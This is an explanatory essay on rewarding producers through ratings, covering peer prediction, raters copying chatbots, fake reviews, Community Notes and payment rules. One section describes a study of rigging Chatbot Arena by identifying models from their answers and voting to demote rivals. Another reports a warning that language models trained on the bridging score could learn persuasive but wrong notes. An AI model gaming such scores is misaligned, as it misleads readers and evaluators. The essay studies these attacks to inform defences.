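Dasgupta and Ghosh thought that checking raters against known answers would waste too much effort at the scale needed to motivate them. Their alternative belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which judge each rater by comparison with other raters. Paying for simple agreement would not work, because raters could all call everything "good" without reading it. Dasgupta and Ghosh therefore subtract the agreement that would have happened anyway:

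payment = agreement on the same item − agreement on different items

The payer estimates the second term by comparing one rater's label for one item with another rater's label for a different item. Suppose half the recipes are good and half are bad, and two honest raters are each right 80% of the time. On the same recipe, both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. On different recipes, they agree half the time. The table compares these honest pairs with pairs who make no effort.

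| What both raters do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on different items | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly, each right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always say "good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Copy the same AI model | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without the last row, the scheme works well. A rater does best by being careful and honest if everyone else is, which makes honest effort a Nash equilibrium. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no other equilibrium pays raters more. They also proved that if each item has some chance, however small, of going to a trustworthy rater, honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium, even if the payer doesn't know which raters are trustworthy.

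The payment still has to cover the rater's effort. If judging a recipe takes 40 cents' worth of a rater's time, each unit of payment must be worth at least $2.22, because 0.18 × $2.22 is about 40 cents. The rater could gain $2.22, gain nothing or lose $2.22 on a single pair of comparisons, depending on how the labels happened to match. The payer can reduce this risk by averaging over many items and adding a guaranteed base payment for each one, as *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) does.

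Taste is harder to accommodate because the proofs assume that every item really is good or bad and that a careful rater is right at least half the time. Suppose a rater dislikes most of what other people enjoy and so gives the popular answer only 20% of the time. Paired with an ordinary honest rater, this person agrees on the same recipe 32% of the time and earns 0.32 − 0.50, or −0.18. They would earn more by guessing what other people like. A payer who wants to know the most common opinion may not mind, but this incentive to hide unusual tastes is a problem for one who wants to serve them.

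### When raters can all ask the same AI model

In the 2013 model, a rater who makes no effort is right half the time. That assumption no longer holds now that raters can copy a chatbot's answers. As the table shows, two raters who copy the same chatbot earn 0.50 each, nearly three times as much as honest raters. They earn this whether or not the chatbot is right, as long as it calls half the recipes good.

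Copying the model can pay more than rating honestly, even when everyone else is honest. If the model is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to people's mistakes, someone who copies it agrees with an honest rater on 74% of shared recipes. The copier earns 0.24, compared with 0.18 for an honest rater.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a fix. The payer also has an AI model label the items, then applies the same formula but compares different items only if the model gave them the same label. Two raters who copied the model say "good" about every recipe it labelled good. Among those recipes, they agree as often on different recipes as on the same one, so they earn nothing.

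Honest raters still earn something, because they notice differences among recipes that the model treats alike. If the model is right 80% of the time, an honest rater will call 68% of its "good" recipes good. Two such raters agree 68% of the time when they rate the same recipe and 56.5% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²) when they rate different ones. The payment is the difference, about 0.115. If the model is right 95% of the time, the payment falls to about 0.034. As AI models get better at predicting human judgement, the payer must therefore spend more per unit to make independent judgement worthwhile.

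The calculation assumes that raters and payer get identical answers from the model. In practice, a model can answer the same question differently each time, and raters may use a different model from the payer's. Zhang and colleagues proved that no other strategy earns raters much more than honesty if the payer's AI labels account for nearly everything that raters' AI labels have in common with one another and with the truth. This condition generally failed in their tests of five models. Two separate sets of answers from one model still had something in common that a third set did not explain.

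A weaker condition mostly held. After accounting for the payer's AI labels, people's labels had more in common with other people's labels than with a chatbot's, provided the payer and the cheater used the same model. This is enough to make honesty pay better than working on some items and guessing or copying the rest, but it does not protect against a rater who forms a real opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's. The payer would also have to guess which model its raters use.

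Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 3,459 social media comments labelled for hatefulness, offensiveness or toxicity and on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers. They replaced some of the original raters with simulated cheaters, who copied an AI model, guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common label. They measured success by the probability that a genuine rater scores higher than a cheater, which is 0.5 for a useless method and 1 for a perfect one. With cheaters copying GPT-4, the new method averaged 0.85 on the chatbot comparisons, while peer prediction without the repair averaged 0.70 and simple agreement 0.65. In the worst tenth of trials, the new method scored 0.77, but the unrepaired one fell to 0.43, which means it tended to rank cheaters above genuine raters. On the social media comments, the repair improved the average by only 0.01 or 0.02.

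These results are encouraging for a payer who wants to find cheaters, but they are a weak basis for deciding pay. At 0.85, a cheater outscores a genuine rater in about 15% of pairings. The cheaters were also simulated, and no real rater had the chance to adapt to the rule. The strongest model tested was GPT-4, which is now old. On the chatbot comparisons, even its labels had more in common with people's labels than two experts' labels had with each other before the repair.

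### How many paid raters use AI

Published estimates of AI use in online studies vary widely, partly because some are shares of people and others are shares of work. The best evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least once a week with their records of completed studies on Prolific. Although 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at some point, it contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. That share showed no detectable rise between December 2022 and February 2026, and 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

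About three-quarters of these people also used other chatbots more than once a month, and the researchers could not see what they did there, so 1% may be too low. But people who seldom use ChatGPT probably also rely on it less for studies.

Some of the details should worry anyone who buys ratings. About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector does not check because it screens only free text. More than half involved opinions, preferences or other personal responses. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 in which the instructions were known to forbid AI. They approved unassisted submissions at about the same rate. AI use was more common in better-paid studies, even after Sehgal and colleagues adjusted for how long the work took.

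Higher estimates mostly concern written answers. In an experiment with 250 people, Xu and Malkin's *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found signs of AI use in fewer than 10% of participants from Prolific but more than 80% of those from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used AI in some of their survey work. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports evident AI use in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory. A payer should therefore expect AI use to depend heavily on where it recruits raters and what type of question it asks.

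Software that completes whole studies by itself still seems rare. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says the company compared ten platforms and detected such software in at most 1% of responses on every platform except Mechanical Turk. Prolific has an obvious interest in this finding. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the suspicious responses showed poor comprehension, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots.

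Nobody has published a comparable count for people who rate answers for AI companies. One contractor told Cox that people lose their jobs for using AI "all the time", and Mercor, which supplies such workers, says it removes anyone it catches. Another worker, quoted by New Scientist and then by HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, said that only the most careless get caught. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. A star rating has no wording or punctuation, so reviewers could check only how fast it was done.

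Asking raters not to use AI costs almost nothing, and Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid it. But few of the participants they didn't ask had used it either, so the request may have made little difference. Blocking copy and paste reduced AI use on Mechanical Turk but also led to worse answers, and it would not stop a rater from reading a chatbot's verdict and entering the same rating. Payers who don't need unaided opinions may choose to give raters AI help openly.

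### Does payment itself make people careless?

Santy and colleagues think that the usual response of adding bonuses and checks does not address the cause. In their view, payment replaces people's own reasons for doing a task well. As those reasons weaken, the payer has to offer more money and impose tighter control, and workers care even more about finishing quickly, which naturally leads them to copy from a chatbot. Splitting work into tiny, repetitive tasks makes this worse because people lose sight of what the work is for.

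Their main psychological evidence is a 1973 experiment with preschool children who liked drawing. Some expected a reward for it, some received a surprise reward and the rest received nothing. After the rewards stopped, the children who had expected a reward spent less time drawing than the others. Judges also rated their drawings slightly lower in quality.

The drawing experiment is most relevant to volunteers and buyers. A cook who enjoys reviewing recipes might lose interest if the site started paying 40 cents a review and later stopped. The experiment is less relevant to hired workers, since few people would rate 200 lentil soups for pleasure. For them, the direct evidence supports payment. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) randomly assigned 800 online workers to four payment schemes. Higher pay produced better work, and workers who knew in advance that they could earn a performance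 bonus did best. An unexpected bonus had no such effect, so gratitude does not explain the improvement. The researchers inferred that better-paid workers tried harder because they wanted to make sure their work was accepted.

Such experiments measure how people work on one job, whereas Santy and colleagues are concerned with motivation over months or years. The contractors' accounts give some support to their argument. One who had used AI told Cox that they "felt no joy in the work". Higher pay was also linked to AI use on Prolific, which fits the argument, although better-paid tasks may have been harder. But AI use there was low, which counts against the idea that payment by itself ruins human data. Many of those workers had completed hundreds of paid studies and still did nearly all of them without ChatGPT.

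Santy and colleagues suggest collecting data through games. In the ESP Game, launched in 2004, players described pictures for fun and produced millions of image labels. But they know of no game that has supplied data for machine learning over a long period, and they accept that a good one is hard to design. A payer who makes money from unpaid raters may also lose their trust. Some users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, altered or deleted their answers when they learned that others were profiting from them.

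A payer can combine unpaid buyers and volunteers with hired raters. It can thank the unpaid raters and show them what their ratings changed, and hire others to judge the items that nobody volunteers for. Paying volunteers for each rating would be the riskiest choice, because it could weaken their interest in the work and give them a reason to hurry.

### Refusing to pay for poor work

If fear of rejection makes workers try harder, a payer might get more effort by rejecting more work. Hu and Zhao model this as an auction in which every worker bids effort and only the best submissions win payment. Capable workers respond by doing better work. Less capable ones do worse work as the pool grows, because they have little chance of winning. Workers as a group are still better off, because a payer who doesn't have to pay for worthless submissions will offer more for good ones. Hu and Zhao recommend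 that platforms charge payers a fee for each rejection, rather than give full refunds and limit the number of rejections. The fee gives payers a reason to reject only work that is bad enough to justify paying it.

The model assumes that the payer can rank submissions by quality, which is possible for translations but usually not for opinions about soup. On Prolific, researchers rejected only 0.3% of the unassisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 44 researchers who had noticed AI use in their own data. Of these, 30% took no action, about 39% rejected submissions and 16% withheld payment.

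Caution about refusing to pay for ratings flagged as AI-generated is reasonable when AI use is rare. Suppose 1% of 1,000 ratings come from AI, and a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of honest ratings. It will flag nine AI ratings and about 50 honest ones. If the payer rejects them all, roughly 85% of the unpaid ratings will be honest.

Mistaken rejections do lasting damage. Hu and Zhao cite research in which rejected workers went on to avoid unfamiliar clients and take only low-risk tasks. For someone rating recipes, the safest choice is the rating everyone else will probably give. Rejection can also become a way of not paying. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker in India who spent about three days comparing chatbot answers for the platform Outlier and earned roughly $20 to $30. Outlier then suspended the account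 for an unspecified policy breach and paid the worker nothing.

Judging raters on their whole record is fairer and more accurate than judging single ratings. Sehgal and colleagues recommend it because a few people account for most AI use. In their data, leaving out the 21 heaviest users would cut the share of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%. The recipe site could pay for every completed rating, award bonuses after a few hundred, and stop inviting people who repeatedly fail golden questions or whose ratings add nothing beyond what a chatbot would provide. A careful rater with unusual tastes might miss some bonuses but would still be paid.

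## Combining ratings so that organised groups cannot decide the score

Careful raters cannot protect a score from manipulation if other people can add ratings too. The formula that combines the ratings determines how many cooperating accounts a producer needs to change the score, and how those accounts must behave.

### What an average allows

A plain average gives every account the same influence. The lentil soup's ratings of 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3 average 4 and earn its producer $2. If the producer adds five fake accounts that each give 5 stars, the average rises to 4.5 and the payment to $3. If a rival adds five accounts that each give 1 star, the average falls to 2.5 and the producer earns nothing. A few fakes affect the median, or middle rating, less. Adding two 1-star ratings to the original five would lower the average to 3.14 but leave the median at 4. However, adding five fake 5-star ratings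 would raise the median to 5.

Real people can have the same effect. Suppose ten producers agree to give one another 5 stars. If one of them has a recipe with five honest ratings averaging 3, the other nine raise its score to 4.29, and it earns $2.57 instead of nothing. Producers can also buy favourable reviews or retaliate against critics by marking down their work. Fear of retaliation stops some people from giving honest low ratings.

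Nobody knows exactly how common fake ratings are. *RewardRating* (Vakilinia, Faizian and Khalili, 2022) cites a press investigation that judged one in three TripAdvisor reviews fake. According to the paper, fake ratings are hard to detect because honest customers disagree too. There is a clear motive for faking them, since only 53% of people in a survey it cites would consider a business with fewer than four stars.

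Steemit, a blogging site launched in 2016, rewarded posts with newly issued cryptocurrency according to their votes. A vote's weight depended on how many tokens the voter had locked into the account, so splitting tokens among fake accounts added no weight. But when weight is proportional to tokens, someone with 1% of the active voting tokens can direct about 1% of the rewards to their own posts. Holders could also sell their votes to authors through automated services known as bid bots, so a post's votes reflected what its author had spent on promotion as well as what readers thought of it.

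A payer who hires raters can prevent much of this by choosing who rates what. If 2% of a large panel secretly works for a producer and the site draws five raters at random for each recipe, there is a 10% chance that at least one is an accomplice and a 0.4% chance that at least two are. Buyers and volunteers choose what they rate, so the payer has to protect their scores in some other way.

### Chatbot Arena and votes on other models

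Organised groups can still sway the scores when raters compare items. Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models, shows each user two answers from unnamed models and asks which is better. It fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes together. The obvious way to cheat is to work out which answers come from a favoured model and always vote for them. But the site has more than 190 models, so any one model appears in only about 1% of comparisons. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that gaining a single place this way takes more than 10,000 votes.

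Min and colleagues found a more efficient method, which exploits the links between scores. Suppose the favoured model ranks just below a rival. When the rival is compared with a third model, the attacker votes for the third model. The rival's score falls, and the favoured model can overtake it without taking part in the comparison. The attacker has to recognise every model from its answers to do this. A classifier that the researchers trained on 25 models identified the right one about 79% of the time on new prompts.

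They tested the attack on a copy of around 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models, to avoid corrupting the live site. With 20,000 rigged votes, the favoured model rose four places on average if the attacker acted only when it appeared, and about ten if the attacker rigged every vote. A few hundred votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. In one test, the favoured model gained five or six places even though it never appeared in the new comparisons.

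The largest gains are for an attacker who always knows which models are answering. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, an attacker who had the past voting records gained five places on average, and one who had only the public scores gained three. A payer can therefore make rigging harder by keeping individual votes private, but outsiders then cannot check the scores.

The defences were only partly effective. Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the crudest strategy. A statistical test for unusual voters worked until the attacker cast about 20% of votes normally, which cut the test's accuracy to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15%. Discarding votes for an unlikely winner still left a gain of six or seven places, even under the strictest setting. It would also discard honest votes for a new model that was better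 than its score suggested.

### Counting only buyers' ratings

Many shops label ratings from people who bought the item, or count them separately. These raters have at least had the chance to use the product, and anyone faking such ratings has to buy the item with each fake account. For example, a rival who wants to give a $10 AI-generated cookbook twenty 1-star ratings has to spend $200, most of which goes to the cookbook's producer.

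The rule is much weaker against the producer. A digital product costs almost nothing to supply, so a producer who buys its own product loses little more than the shop's commission. If the shop keeps 30% of each sale, a 5-star rating costs the producer $3 for a $10 cookbook and about 30 cents for a 99-cent one. The producer can also privately refund real customers in exchange for 5 stars, and these customers have genuine accounts and histories.

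Whether self-purchase is profitable depends on the number of honest ratings. When n ratings average s, one more rating of 5 raises the average by (5 − s) / (n + 1). Suppose a payer awards $1,000 per point of average rating. For a cookbook with 99 ratings averaging 4, a fake 5 costs $3 and adds 0.01 points, worth $10. With 999 ratings it adds only 0.001 points, worth $1, so the producer loses money. New items are therefore the easiest to inflate, and a generator can produce them constantly.

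Ratings can also become less informative without any fraud. In *Ratings & Reciprocity*, Johnen and Ng model buyers who reward a seller with a good rating when they feel they got value for money. Sellers in the model charge less at first to collect good ratings and profit from them later, which inflates ratings. Reminders and payments for rating worsen the problem because they bring in more ratings that each carry less information.

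Ratings on labour marketplaces also inflate because a four-star rating may keep a freelancer from getting the next job. Clients who were merely satisfied therefore have a reason to give five stars, and as more of them do so, four stars looks even worse. Under the recipe site's rule, if the typical score rose from 3.5 to 4.5 with no change in the recipes, the typical payment would rise from $1 to $3.

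### Rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree

Buying or recruiting supporters is easiest among people who are alike. Bridging takes advantage of this by giving a high score only to items that appeal to people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, which began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Birdwatch originally approved a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", a rule that a coordinated group could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced it:

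rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean measures the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and the rater intercept measures one person's leniency. The factors represent viewpoint. When a rater's factor and a note's factor have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. When the signs differ, it predicts a lower one. The algorithm infers the factors from who has agreed with whom in the past, without any data on party membership.

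A note's intercept is the part of its approval that rater leniency and shared viewpoint don't explain, so Community Notes uses it as the note's score. The algorithm finds all these numbers by minimising the squared gap between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty for large values. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so the algorithm attributes as much approval as it can to viewpoint, and a note gets a high intercept only if raters with different factors approve of it. In the 2022 version, a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear publicly.

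Suppose 80 raters belong to one camp, with a factor of +1, and 20 belong to the other, with a factor of −1. All the raters are equally lenient, and the penalties are small enough to ignore. The example uses an overall mean of 0.17, which *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports for X's full data. If item A has intercept i and factor f, the model has to satisfy 0.17 + i + f = 0.95 in the larger camp and 0.17 + i − f = 0.05 in the smaller one. Adding the two equations gives 0.34 + 2i = 1, so i = 0.33.

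| | Approval in camp of 80 | Approval in camp of 20 | Average | Item factor | Item intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 95% | 5% | 77% | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Item B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.53 |

The average puts item A first, and bridging puts item B first. Only B passes the threshold of 0.40.

In this simple case, the size of a camp does not affect the intercept. If A's producer adds 1,000 accounts that behave like the larger camp, the average rises to 93% but the intercept stays at 0.33. Accounts that behave like the smaller camp have a much larger effect. If the producer builds up ten accounts that usually rate as that camp does and then has them approve A, the camp's approval rises from 5% to 37% and A's intercept rises to 0.49, which is enough to pass. Under bridging, a producer therefore gains less from using existing supporters and more from impersonating opponents.

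Wojcik and colleagues tested the method by showing Twitter users misleading posts with or without a note. In December 2021, notes chosen by bridging made people 41% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Democrats found bridged notes more helpful than the alternatives by about three percentage points, and Republicans by about ten. The 41% figure probably overstates the effect, because the researchers used that survey to choose the algorithm. A second survey in April 2022, which included some notes that scored too low to be published, found a 26% reduction.

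Bridging removes the influence of shared taste, but a false note can still score well if each camp approves it. With 90% approval in each camp, its intercept is 0.73, well above item B's. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, warn that language models trained to maximise the score could learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong, or adopt a bland style that offends nobody. Several of these researchers work on Community Notes and favour letting AI write for it, which makes the warning more credible.

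The method also suits some kinds of quality better than others. An excellent vegan recipe that vegans love and other people ignore looks like item A. A payer who wants accurate advice may want to penalise content that only one group likes, but a payer who wants good recipes for every taste should compare scores within each group of readers instead.

### How organised raters attack bridging

Truong and colleagues ran the public Community Notes code on simulated raters and notes whose true qualities they knew. When each of 2,000 raters judged all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the notes that deserved publication. When they copied the sparse pattern of ratings on X, where most raters see few notes, it missed 30–40%, even though all the raters were honest and unpolarised.

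Next they added "bad raters", who marked down notes they recognised as helpful. Community Notes has a filter that drops anyone whose ratings match the final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. The filter removed most bad raters while there were few of them. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, they shifted the final decisions enough that the filter no longer removed them, and the algorithm published no helpful notes.

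In the simulation, raters who targeted one side's notes could block all of that side's helpful notes once they made up about 20% of raters, and the other side's notes were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or rated mainly one side's notes, as few as 5% could block 90% of the targeted notes. A payer might notice such an attack from the fall in one side's published notes, from about 20% to 1% in the simulation.

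These are large groups, since 12% of the 1.15 million raters in X's data is about 138,000 people. But the simulation scatters bad raters across notes at random, and a group whose members all rated the same note would probably need far fewer. In one case reported by Columbia Journalism Review, a conspiracy-minded account promoted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, and a note refuting it earned "helpful" status after about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and another. Notes can lose their status for other reasons, so the appeals do not prove that subscribers caused the change, but they show that people do organise to change scores.

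### Giving some raters more influence

The payer can respond by giving more weight to raters with a good record, but a good record is hard to define when there are no correct answers. In September 2022 Community Notes introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when someone's rating matches a note's final status and falls when it does not. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes.

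*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found signs that this pushed people to conform. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between ratings and viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Posts on controversial subjects also drew relatively fewer notes.

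Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, in the middle of the period studied, so other changes may explain part of this. Alimohammadi and colleagues tried to allow for newcomers by comparing them with established raters, and found that the established raters shifted more. A weaker link with viewpoint could also be an improvement if people were judging notes more fairly. But raters do have an incentive to hide unusual opinions, as they do in peer prediction.

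Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead weight people by how predictable their ratings are after the model accounts for their leniency and viewpoint, so someone who consistently disagrees with the majority keeps their influence. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, object to equating consistency with quality, because a partisan who always votes for one side is very consistent but reveals nothing about the notes.

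Their own method multiplies the note intercept by a number for each rater, which measures how closely that person's ratings follow the quality estimated from everyone's ratings. A value of 1 gives ordinary influence. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American election, the typical rater stayed near 1 and the lowest 1% fell to 0.48 or less. The method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to come equally close to its own later estimates, but this comparison would not detect an error present in both the early and later estimates.

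Goyal and colleagues then simulated coordinated attacks. They formed 100 groups of 10 to 80 real raters with established records, and had each group give the lowest rating to as many good notes from the other side as it had members. The squared change in the targets' scores was 8–39% smaller than under the existing method, so the scores typically moved only 4–22% less. The attackers' honest history protected them, and a patient group could build one before attacking.

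The payer also has to choose how much influence new raters start with. In this method they start at 1, so a new fake account has full influence until it misbehaves. Starting them at 0 would make fake accounts less useful but slow the scoring of new items. An expert who spots a flaw that everyone else has missed still loses influence unless other raters come to agree.

### A guarantee when most raters may be dishonest

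All these methods take the raters' collective opinion as the standard, so they fail once attackers control that opinion. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that a payer can still identify good items when most raters are dishonest, provided it judges a few items itself.

In this setting, n raters judge m items, each with a true quality between 0 and 1. At least a fraction α of the raters are reliable, but the payer does not know which ones. The others may do anything, including colluding, studying how reliable raters behave and rating some items honestly to gain credibility. The payer wants to find the fraction β of items with the highest quality.

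The proof needs four main assumptions:

- The payer assigns items to raters at random.
- Reliable raters make independent errors.
- Reliable raters' average judgements roughly follow the payer's own ranking, although some may be harsher than others.
- The payer judges its own random sample of items after the raters have submitted their ratings, so that attackers cannot prepare for it.

In the simplest case, there are as many raters as items and reliable raters match the payer's judgements on average. With 99% probability, the payer can then select a set whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best set. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this takes:

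ratings per rater ≈ 1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴)

items judged by the payer ≈ 1 / (β × ε²)

Neither number depends on how many items or raters there are. If the payer wants the best tenth of the recipes with ε = 0.1, it has to judge about 1,000 recipes, whether the site has 100,000 or 10 million.

The method works because reliable raters broadly agree, so they form a large cluster with similar rankings. If 20% of raters are reliable, at most five separate clusters can be that large. The payer compares each cluster's ranking with its own judgements and keeps the ranking that fits best. Two raters have seldom judged the same items, so the algorithm first infers each person's favourites from the overall pattern of ratings. It also fixes how many favourites each person may have, so a spammer can't gain influence by giving half of all items the top rating.

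The payer's own judgements are essential when fewer than half the raters are reliable. Attackers could copy the reliable raters' behaviour but swap the items around, for example by giving each soup the rating that reliable raters would give a particular cake. Their ratings would be just as consistent as the reliable raters' ratings, so the payer could not tell from the ratings alone which group to trust.

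The formula for raters is far less practical because, with half the raters reliable and the same targets, it gives 800,000 ratings per person. Steinhardt and colleagues think this is probably more than necessary and mention that it might be reduced to about 1 / (α × β × ε²), or 2,000. Less accurate raters also weaken the guarantee. If reliable raters give the correct yes-or-no answer only 60% of the time, the limit on the shortfall is nearly four times as high as for raters who match the payer on average.

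The guarantee covers only the average quality of the selected set. If items are either good or worthless and ε is 0.1, 100 of every 1,000 selected recipes could be worthless ones that displaced good ones, and their producers would still be paid. The theorem also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors, which fails if they copy the same chatbot or fall for the same misleading recipe. It therefore protects the payer from dishonest raters, but not from a generator that deceives honest ones. For a smaller scheme, the most useful lesson is to judge a random sample after the ratings are in and use it to decide which raters to believe.

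### A market in ratings

Vakilinia and colleagues propose making people pay to rate. In RewardRating, a person who thinks a restaurant deserves four stars buys a four-star coin. The score is the average star level of all the coins. The buyer can later sell the coin back for less than it cost, and the difference goes to existing holders as a reward. If the new coin is above the current score, only holders of coins above the score share the reward, and those closest to the new coin get the most. If it is below, the reward is shared in the same way among holders of coins below the score. People therefore profit if later raters agree with them about which way the score should move.

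In the researchers' example, a coin costs $2 and sells back for $1. A restaurant has four 1-star coins, four 2-star coins, two 3-star coins and one 4-star coin, so its score is 2. When its dishonest owner buys a 5-star coin, the score rises to 2.25, the holder of the 4-star coin receives 50 cents, and the holders of the 3-star coins receive 25 cents each.

Vakilinia and colleagues argue that the cost of an attack rises steeply, because raising the score to 4 would take 22 such coins, or $44. But their reward formula returns much of that money. When the owner buys a second 5-star coin, the first one earns half of the $1 reward, and by the last purchase the owner's existing coins earn about 98 cents. Over all 22 purchases, the owner gets back $18.90 of the $22 in rewards, and can recover another $22 by selling the coins. The attack therefore ties up some money but costs only about $3. Limiting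 each person to one coin would prevent this only if the site could reliably detect fake accounts, which was the original problem.

Vakilinia and colleagues acknowledge that RewardRating cannot prevent fake ratings and that it excludes people who do not want to invest. They also expect each holder's return to shrink as the number of holders grows. To address this, they propose fixing the number of coins and having the system buy back the oldest ones at a profit to their holders, using money charged to the business being rated. They warn that without an outside source of money, the arrangement could become a Ponzi scheme. The rewards also depend on what later buyers do, regardless of the quality of the food, so someone who expects the dishonest owner to keep buying 5-star coins can profit by buying one too.

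## Turning the score into payment

Once the payer trusts the score, it can pay producers in four main ways. It can pay in proportion to the score, pay a fixed sum for each item above a threshold, award prizes to the best items, or let producers with good scores submit more. These rules reward different kinds of effort, and some leave the payer very vulnerable to a producer who can generate items for almost nothing.

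### Proportional payments, thresholds and prizes

The recipe site's rule of two dollars for every point above 3 is proportional, with each extra tenth of a point earning 20 cents, so a producer will keep improving a recipe as long as the next tenth costs less than that. But the payment never falls below zero, which rewards luck. A recipe that deserves 2.5 costs its producer nothing if it scores 2.5 and earns 80 cents if a few generous raters lift it to 3.4. If the site also charged $2 for every point below 3, good and bad luck would cancel out, and the producer would lose a dollar on average for each such recipe.

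A threshold rule might pay $20 for any recipe that scores at least 4. Producers then have no reason to improve a recipe beyond 4, or to work on one that cannot reach 4. A small difference in score near the threshold can also change the payment by $20. For example, ratings of 5, 4, 4, 4 and 2 average 3.8, and one fake 5 raises the average to 4. That fake rating earns the producer 40 cents under the proportional rule and $20 under the threshold rule.

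Economic theory gives some support to cutting off the weakest items. In 2011 Arpita Ghosh and Preston McAfee modelled contributors who want attention and choose whether to contribute and how much effort to make. As Ghosh explains in *Social Computing and User-generated Content*, these contributors flood a site with poor work if exposure does not depend on quality. A simple rule that eliminates some contributions brings quality close to the best possible as the audience grows, while the number of contributors also keeps growing. A strict threshold can still discourage people who would have improved. Marginal Revolution's *Words to live by* (2023) quotes a model by the economist Karthik Srinivasan in which showing some low-quality content gives producers attention and so increases the supply of good content. That argument does not apply to an AI generator, because it does not need encouragement.

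Prizes reward a producer for beating others. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) analyses how dividing the prize money affects quality when all producers have the same costs. Suppose three producers compete for $30, a perfect recipe costs $30 to make, and a recipe half as good costs $15. If the winner takes everything, the paper's formulas imply that the best recipe will average 60% of perfect quality. If the top two share the money equally, the best recipe will average only 45%. The average across all three recipes is 33% in both cases, because competition makes producers spend, on average, everything they win. When each improvement costs more than the last, sharing the money equally among everyone except the lowest-ranked producer gives the highest average quality. A payer who will publish only one recipe should therefore prefer a single large prize, while one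 who will publish them all should spread the money.

Prizes also reward repeated attempts. If someone submitted 1,000 recipes that all deserve a 3, and five people rated each one with a typical error of about one star, the luckiest recipe would average about 4.4. It could beat a single careful entry that deserves a 4.

Many platforms instead divide a fixed pool among producers, as YouTube does with Shorts. Zhu and colleagues found that if each producer's share is proportional to quality, a producer's decision to enter depends only on how cheaply they can make something slightly better than worthless. Suppose 100 recipes, each with a quality of 0.8 out of 1, share $1,000 and earn $10 each. Another producer then spends $100 to add 5,000 recipes with a quality of 0.1, at 2 cents each. The new recipes have 500 of the 580 total quality points, so they earn about $862, and each good recipe now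 earns $1.38. This happens even if every score is accurate. Paying only the 100 highest-ranked recipes would prevent it, because accurate scores would rank all 5,000 poor recipes below the good ones.

### When the score covers only part of the job

Ratings measure some parts of a producer's work much better than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that this can make it unwise to pay for the measurable parts. In their main model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the burden of the work depends only on the total attention given. Higher pay for one task then draws attention away from the others. The harder a task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for the tasks that compete with it for attention. The best contract may be a fixed wage even when the employer can measure some of the work well.

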